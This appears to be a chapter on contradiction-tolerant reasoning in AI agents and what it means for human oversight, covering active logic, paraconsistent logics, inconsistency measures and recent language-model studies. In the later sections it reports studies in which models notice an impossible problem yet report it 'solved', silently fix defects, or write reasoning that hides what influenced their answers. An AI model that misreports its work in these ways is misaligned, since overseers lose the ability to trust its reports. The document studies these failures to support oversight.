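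Purang did report a success rate for a program that draws conclusions from rules with exceptions, such as "birds typically fly", and corrects itself when they conflict. The program solved 46 of 93 problems from the research literature. Purang judged that it would have solved another 23 because they were similar to those, and that 23 more were beyond it, which leaves one problem unaccounted for. The paper's figure of 75 percent includes the similar problems, which Purang never ran, so the program was shown to solve only about half of the 93.

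### The delay before detection

An active logic detects a contradiction only once both A and not-A are in the store. Until then, the conflict may be hidden in premises that the agent hasn't combined. Anderson and Perlis argue that this is often good enough, since a hidden contradiction that causes trouble may eventually show up as a direct one. They also point out that no agent with a sufficiently expressive language can do much better, because consistency is undecidable in general. But if a hidden contradiction leads to an irreversible action, detecting it later can't undo that action.

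The delay can continue even after the agent has noted a contradiction. Goldberg and Perlis, in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, demonstrate this with ALMA 2.0, an implementation from Goldberg's 2022 dissertation. The program believes that all molluscs have shells, that cephalopods are molluscs, and that cephalopods have no shells. It then learns that Steve is a cephalopod. At every step, the experimenters ask whether it believes that Steve has a shell:

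| Belief state asked about | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | No | The beliefs that he has and doesn't have a shell contradict each other |
| Step 5 | Yes and no | The program has derived both beliefs again |
| Step 8 | No | The program has reinstated the belief that he has no shell |

When the program detects the renewed contradiction at step 6, it distrusts the two conflicting answers and repairs the cause by changing its rule to "molluscs *typically* have shells" and recording Steve as an exception. This is a much better repair than deleting a belief about Steve, because the rule would have caused the same problem with every other cephalopod. But anyone who relied on the "yes" at step 5 would have relied on a belief the program had already distrusted once.

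Detecting contradictions sooner takes more computation. An agent that combines all its beliefs at every step finds hidden conflicts in the fewest steps, but each step takes longer as its belief store grows. Purang's system lets the designer limit the number of inferences per step, which shortens each step but can leave conflicts hidden longer. Even a simple lookup takes time proportional to the size of the belief store, so the Maryland group moved old beliefs out of active memory into a searchable log. Storing derivations also uses resources. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues expect this extra load to be negligible for everyday reasoning, which tends to use short chains of inference, but not for mathematics, so an agent that checks its own long proofs is one of the harder cases.

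The loop can also get stuck, so Anderson and Perlis keep it simple. They treat a lack of progress as another violated expectation, which means an agent that spends too long on a repair will notice and can abandon it.

### Repairs that remove the wrong belief

Purang states that it is impossible in general to determine the cause of an inconsistency, and that the program may misidentify the cause even in the special case of rules with exceptions. The program's main protection is that later information can expose the mistake and start another repair.

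That protection is weaker than it looks for an agent's beliefs about itself. If the file-moving agent wrongly reinstates C, it goes back to believing that the old files are safe to delete, and the monitoring routine may not report again. The agent will discover its mistake only if something else produces not-C. Steve's case was easier because a sensible general principle favors a rule about a narrower category over one about a broader category. No equally obvious principle exists for choosing between a planner and a monitor. Designers have to supply the ranking of sources in SNePS, just as they have to supply the priorities used in belief revision theory.

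### Later approaches

Brody and Perlis have since applied the idea of reasoning in time to single thoughts. Their *Diasynchronic Logic* (2022) models a single sentence as it unfolds, and the agent's awareness of it, so the agent can change a thought before it is complete. They say this lets a sentence refer to itself without paradox.

Other researchers have developed similar designs. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning as a Temporal Activity* (2014) describes a controller that takes in observations, guides the reasoning, carries out actions and revises beliefs whenever a contradiction appears. It searches for the cause among the assumptions that aren't part of the underlying logic. That logic is consistent, so at least one of those assumptions must have contributed to the contradiction.

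*A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023) models an agent that reasons normally until its observations rule out every possibility it had allowed for. It then looks for new starting assumptions that fit what it has observed. The modeled agent automatically believes everything that follows from its information, so it detects a contradiction as soon as one exists. A real program can't do that, and the model leaves out the detection delay that active logic tries to manage.

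Agents built on large language models have the same problem in a less formal setting. *SHIELDA* (2025), a system for handling errors in such agents, lists "contradictory reasoning" as one type of fault, for example when an agent asserts a claim at one stage of a task and denies it at another without learning anything new in between. One remedy it cites is to check for conflicting premises at each stage, before the agent acts. The file-moving agent should also check before it acts, since it can't undo a deletion. But if its monitoring routine hasn't reported yet, the check will find only the planner's note and won't detect a contradiction.

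## What would tolerating contradictions mean for reliability and oversight?

An agent's own checks can miss a contradiction, or find it too late. People who oversee the agent might catch what it misses, but they can't follow every inference. They depend on its reports about what it believes, what it has checked and why it acted.

### What an overseer needs from an agent's reports

For those reports to be useful, three things have to hold:

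- A report rules something out. If "my planner checked this step" is compatible with the planner not having checked it, the overseer has learned nothing about the planner.
- Contradictions are visible. An overseer who sees only the planner's note gets a false picture, even though the note really is in the store.
- A contradiction the agent knows about doesn't affect its decisions without the overseer finding out.

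None of the main designs meets all three automatically:

| Need | Gaps (K3) | Gluts (LP) | Detect and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports rule something out | only while the store is consistent | not through "not" alone | yes, until the next revision |
| Contradictions are visible | no | yes, if the agent reports both entries | only in the history |
| No silent effect on decisions | no protection | protects unrelated conclusions | only after the agent withdraws everything that depended on the conflict |

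A K3 agent with two conflicting log entries can prove any report. Its designers could avoid this by recording the conflict as a gap, but then the conflict would look like a missing record, and the overseer might search for that record instead of looking for the faulty module.

An LP agent can keep both entries, but because of the exclusion problem, its report that a step is not safe doesn't rule out that the step is also safe. The simplest remedy is for reports to describe what is in the store, such as "there is an entry that the planner checked this step, and no entry against it", which is false if a contrary entry exists. The overseer must also watch for actions the agent fails to take, since LP can prevent it from concluding that it should stop when a reviewer rejects its plan.

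With detect and repair, an agent's reports can go out of date quickly. ALMA, for example, changed its answer about Steve the cephalopod twice within six steps. Each report therefore needs a timestamp and a list of the beliefs it depends on.

### Halt, repair or tolerate

An agent that finds a contradiction can stop, remove one of the conflicting beliefs and continue, or keep both and flag them for a person. Each policy permits different failures:

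| Policy | Failures it permits |
|---|---|
| Halt on contradiction | A trivial conflict stops important work. Anyone who can add a false report can stop the agent. It may stop halfway through a task. |
| Repair and continue | The agent removes the correct belief. The store then looks consistent, so nobody investigates. |
| Tolerate and flag | Flags pile up unread. Rules that mention the disputed claim may apply in both directions. The cause of the conflict remains. |

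Tolerating contradictions is most harmful when it hides a fault that halting would have revealed. Suppose an update makes the monitoring routine look for check records in the wrong folder. It finds none, so for each of 400 steps it reports that the planner skipped the check. An agent that halts on contradiction stops at the first step, and an engineer who investigates will probably find the folder error quickly. An agent that tolerates contradictions flags each step and continues with any work that doesn't depend on it. It ends up with 400 flags that look like separate disagreements. If the planner did skip the check on step 250, the one correct report looks the same as the 399 wrong ones.

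Classical logic can also reveal inconsistent premises that a paraconsistent logic would not. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small language model that works with Z3, a classical solver. In one transcript, Z3 found the premises unsatisfiable both when the model added a claim and when it added the claim's negation. The model then tested the premises alone and found that they already contradicted each other. A prover for the paraconsistent logic LP would miss this if the contradiction were unrelated to the claim, because it would prove neither the claim nor its negation.

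This warning isn't automatic, since a classical prover that receives only one of the two queries returns an answer that looks normal. But a designer can get both containment and a warning by running a classical consistency check alongside a paraconsistent reasoner. The agent can also apply different policies to different actions. For example, it could keep copying files, hold back any deletion that depends on a disputed claim, and stop entirely if one module causes more than a few flags.

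### Reasoning classically about a paraconsistent agent

An overseer doesn't have to adopt the agent's logic, because they can describe a belief store that holds both A and not-A without contradicting themselves. To predict what the agent will conclude from that store, the overseer needs to know how the agent reasons as well as what the store contains.

*A Paraconsistent Higher Order Logic* (Villadsen, 2002) offers one language for describing both an agent's beliefs and the actual situation. A higher-order logic can describe properties and functions as well as objects, and theorem provers for the classical version already exist. Villadsen adds indeterminate truth values, with a separate one available for each basic claim. "John believes p" means that p holds in every situation that John's beliefs allow. An "integrity" condition requires the basic facts of the actual situation, including which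 situations John's beliefs allow, to be simply true or false. The situations John's beliefs allow don't have to meet this condition.

The overseer can infer that John believes Victoria smiles from "John believes that Victoria smiles and dances", but cannot infer that John believes Victoria dances from "John believes that Gloria smiles and doesn't smile". Villadsen also blocks the inference from this contradiction to "John believes that Victoria dances or doesn't dance", though he calls this debatable. He needs more than one indeterminate value to block it, because with only one, every contradiction would entail every sentence of the form "B or not-B".

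The observer's logic is not fully classical, however. Suppose John's beliefs allow just one situation, in which "Gloria smiles" is indeterminate. By Villadsen's rules, "John believes that Gloria smiles and doesn't smile" is then indeterminate too. An overseer who wants a definite answer about a program's memory should add "this entry is in the store" as a separate basic fact and apply the integrity condition to it.

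Villadsen tests the logic on a medical example in which three experts' statements imply that a patient, John, both has and doesn't have each of two diseases. In this logic, the contradictions about John don't spread to a second patient, Mary, and it follows that she has only the second disease. But this result depends on how the rules are written. If the rule that the diseases exclude each other lacks an operator meaning "definitely", it no longer follows that Mary doesn't have the first disease. An overseer would therefore have to test the formal description of an agent before relying on it.

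### Measuring and logging inconsistency

Learning that a store with thousands of entries is inconsistent isn't very informative. Researchers have therefore proposed inconsistency measures, which give a store a higher number the more inconsistent it is. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) uses as its baseline the "drastic" measure, which only separates consistent stores from inconsistent ones. Another common measure counts minimal inconsistent subsets, which are groups of conflicting entries that would become consistent if any one entry were removed.

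Two properties seem desirable for such a measure. Adding an entry should never lower the number, and removing an entry that is not involved in any conflict should leave it unchanged. *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (2019) points out that the first property suits absolute measures, which give the total amount of inconsistency, but not relative ones, which divide by the size of the store. If two of an agent's five entries conflict, 40 percent of its entries are in conflict. Adding 95 entries that conflict with nothing lowers the figure to 2 percent, although the original conflict remains. The number of minimal inconsistent subsets, an absolute measure, stays at 1.

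A measure of inconsistency can also help locate its cause. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) uses the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a total among contributors. Each entry's share is the average amount it adds to the inconsistency, across all orders of adding the entries. Suppose the planner reports A and two monitors each report not-A, one of them with extra detail. There are two minimal inconsistent subsets, each containing the planner's entry and one monitor's. The planner's entry raises the number of these subsets by 0, 1 or 2 when added first, second or last, so its share is 1. Each monitor's entry has a share of ½. The planner gets the most blame because it is outnumbered, which would be misleading if both monitors were reading the wrong folder.

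*Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) studies measures that process entries as a stream instead of examining the whole store at once, which suits continuous logging. An auditor could then see when inconsistency began to rise and compare that with the dates of software updates. The log should record which measure it uses because, as *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) notes, different measures usually aren't directly comparable. It should also keep deleted entries in a copy the agent can't edit, because removing either side of a conflict lowers the inconsistency score, so a lower score doesn't show that the agent removed the right entry.

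### Do language models notice contradictory premises?

Many current agents run on large language models, which don't store beliefs as a list of sentences or apply fixed inference rules. Overseers still need the same things from these agents' reports, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how well the models provide them.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open-weight models released in 2024 or later. Each contradictory problem included the premise that X₀ is true, five rules leading from X₀ to X₅ ("if X₀ then X₁" and so on), and the premise that X₂ is false. The models had to say whether X₅ is true, and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. Of the seven models without special training in reasoning, six never gave that answer and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts, although all seven had answered perfectly on consistent chains of 128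 rules. The nine reasoning models gave it between 7.5 and 72.5 percent of the time.

These scores may understate how often the models detected conflicting premises, because the prompt didn't say how to answer in that case. "True" is also a defensible answer, because the conclusion follows from X₀ and the rules by detachment, both in classical logic and in any paraconsistent logic that keeps detachment. None of the models was among the strongest available.

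In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested separately whether models notice a contradiction and whether they act on it. They created 108 contradictory tax cases by adding a conflicting fact, for instance that a couple files jointly, to a case in which they file separately. They told six models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to return no answer if the facts didn't determine one. The four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases declined to answer only 0 to 15 percent of the contradictory ones. In 63 to 76 percent, they gave the answer to the original case without indicating a problem. When asked to check the facts instead of solving the case, the same four models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions.

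A simple version of the halting policy is to withhold the answer if the model reports a contradiction during this check. With this policy, all six models declined 70 to 83 percent of the contradictory cases, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Running the solver three times and looking for disagreement flagged only 11 to 35 percent of contradictions, since a model can ignore the same fact in every run and give the same answer.

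The gate caught at least 94 percent of conflicts about filing status for the four accurate models, but only 30 to 59 percent of conflicts about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents may not be real contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent. *ConflictScore* (2026) also found that GPT-5.4-mini identified about 90 percent of conflicts when its task was to look for conflicting evidence.

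Stronger models may notice a contradiction but still misreport the result. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and an impossible one. In one impossible version, a gauge reading contradicts what the mechanics implies about a beam. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". In the first round, in September 2026, three models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 solved a corrected problem and gave the status "solved". In five of those 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program that read only the structured answer would have missed it.

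Here the model repairs a defect without reporting it, and changing the answer form helped. In a second round, Yang and Wang compared the original form with one that offered the status "flawed" and asked for the type of defect. With the new form, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 and 9. But Opus 4.8 solved fewer of the valid problems, 19 instead of 24. Opus 5's 12 rejections with the original form were surprisingly few, and since it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs with the same prompts, an overseer shouldn't rely on a single test.

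### Do a model's answers agree with each other?

A model can also contradict itself when the question contains no contradiction. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare many pairs of items, such as which of two events came first. If a model answers that A came before B, B before C, and C before A, no timeline fits all three answers. The inconsistency score is roughly the share of comparisons that would have to be reversed to make the order consistent. On three sets of 20 dated items, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1 and 10 percent and Llama-3-8B between 24 and 27 percent. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but an overseer could run the same test on a new model and log the score.

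Newer models' answers still depend on how a question is worded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6 percent of groups of logically reworded questions and GPT-5.4-mini on about 60 percent. For questions with nested negations, GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50 percent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that a model may write a correct proof and then reject it when asked to check it, which is a bad sign for designs in which a model reviews its own work.

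Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report moral contradiction rates of up to 78 percent in *Incoherent by Design?*. They used four scenarios, such as whether to lie to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts based on each of three ethical theories and gave them to GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 to 2025. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers compared them in pairs.

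The 78 percent figure comes from one scenario under one theory, where 7 of the 9 pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, the tables add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or about 18 percent. Some of those conflicts look doubtful. In the dementia scenario, one prompt asks whether it is right to lie and another whether it is right to tell the truth, so different answers needn't conflict. In a scenario about library funding, one answer called a policy "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", and the translation turned this into an obligation, which then contradicted another answer that permitted the opposite policy. The study gives some evidence that small models' moral judgements shift with framing, but it doesn't establish how often they contradict themselves.

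### Do explanations match how the model reached its answer?

An overseer may also read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, by giving 12 open-weight reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9 percent. Earlier work had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

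What an overseer sees depends greatly on whether they read the models' private reasoning or only their final answers. By a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. These rates are uncertain because different methods of classifying the same replies gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead removed single steps from the written reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, 74 to 88 percent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks. Most general-purpose models gave the same answer without the removed step. This suggests the step didn't contribute to the answer, although the model might also have had another way to reach it.

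*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that had to report a source faithfully but disagreed with it. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed, it usually overrode the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. A Claude Sonnet model more often argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. An overseer who read the reasoning could catch the second kind of failure, but one who saw only the output might miss both.

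### Why these results do not show explosion

A language model produces text piece by piece, and nothing in that process makes it accept every logical consequence of what it has already accepted. If it applied classical logic and drew every consequence, contradictory tax facts would lead it to every possible tax bill. Sadowski and Chudziak's most accurate models usually gave the bill for the original case. In Islam and colleagues' problems, explosion makes both "True" and "False" derivable, but the models without reasoning training usually followed the chain to "True".

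A language model that tolerates contradictions doesn't necessarily use a paraconsistent logic. It lacks LP's guarantee that unrelated claims can't be proved from a contradiction. It may ignore a contradiction in one prompt and draw a strange conclusion from the same contradiction in another.

It is also disputed whether language models have beliefs in the sense these logics need. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a set of logical formulas and uses the consistency of its answers across contexts to estimate whether that knowledge supports a claim. This is a useful way to assess credibility, but it assumes a single body of knowledge behind the answers. If belief requires a stable attitude, a model that answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another may have no belief on the question, rather than two contradictory ones. And if a belief has to be a separate stored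 item, researchers would have to find such items inside the model before they could say that its beliefs conflict. An overseer can log conflicting answers without deciding whether they express beliefs.

### Where a formal logic could help

The guarantees of a formal logic apply more clearly to software around the model, such as an external reasoner or the agent's memory. Allen and colleagues' program is an external reasoner that queries a language model about individual claims and does the inference itself. BeliefBank, a 2021 system described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is a memory that stores a model's answers, uses a solver to flip those that clash significantly with others, and includes the revised beliefs in later prompts. This can make the model more consistent and accurate, but several related mistakes could outweigh one correct answer. A store with Belnap's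 four values could keep both conflicting answers and their sources, and an overseer could ask for every claim marked "told both".

In either case, something has to translate ordinary language into formal sentences, and a bad translation can create a contradiction or hide one, as the library example shows. The model may also report the task as solved despite a flag in its input. For the file-moving agent, the program that deletes files should therefore check the store directly and refuse any deletion that depends on a disputed claim, whatever status the model reports.
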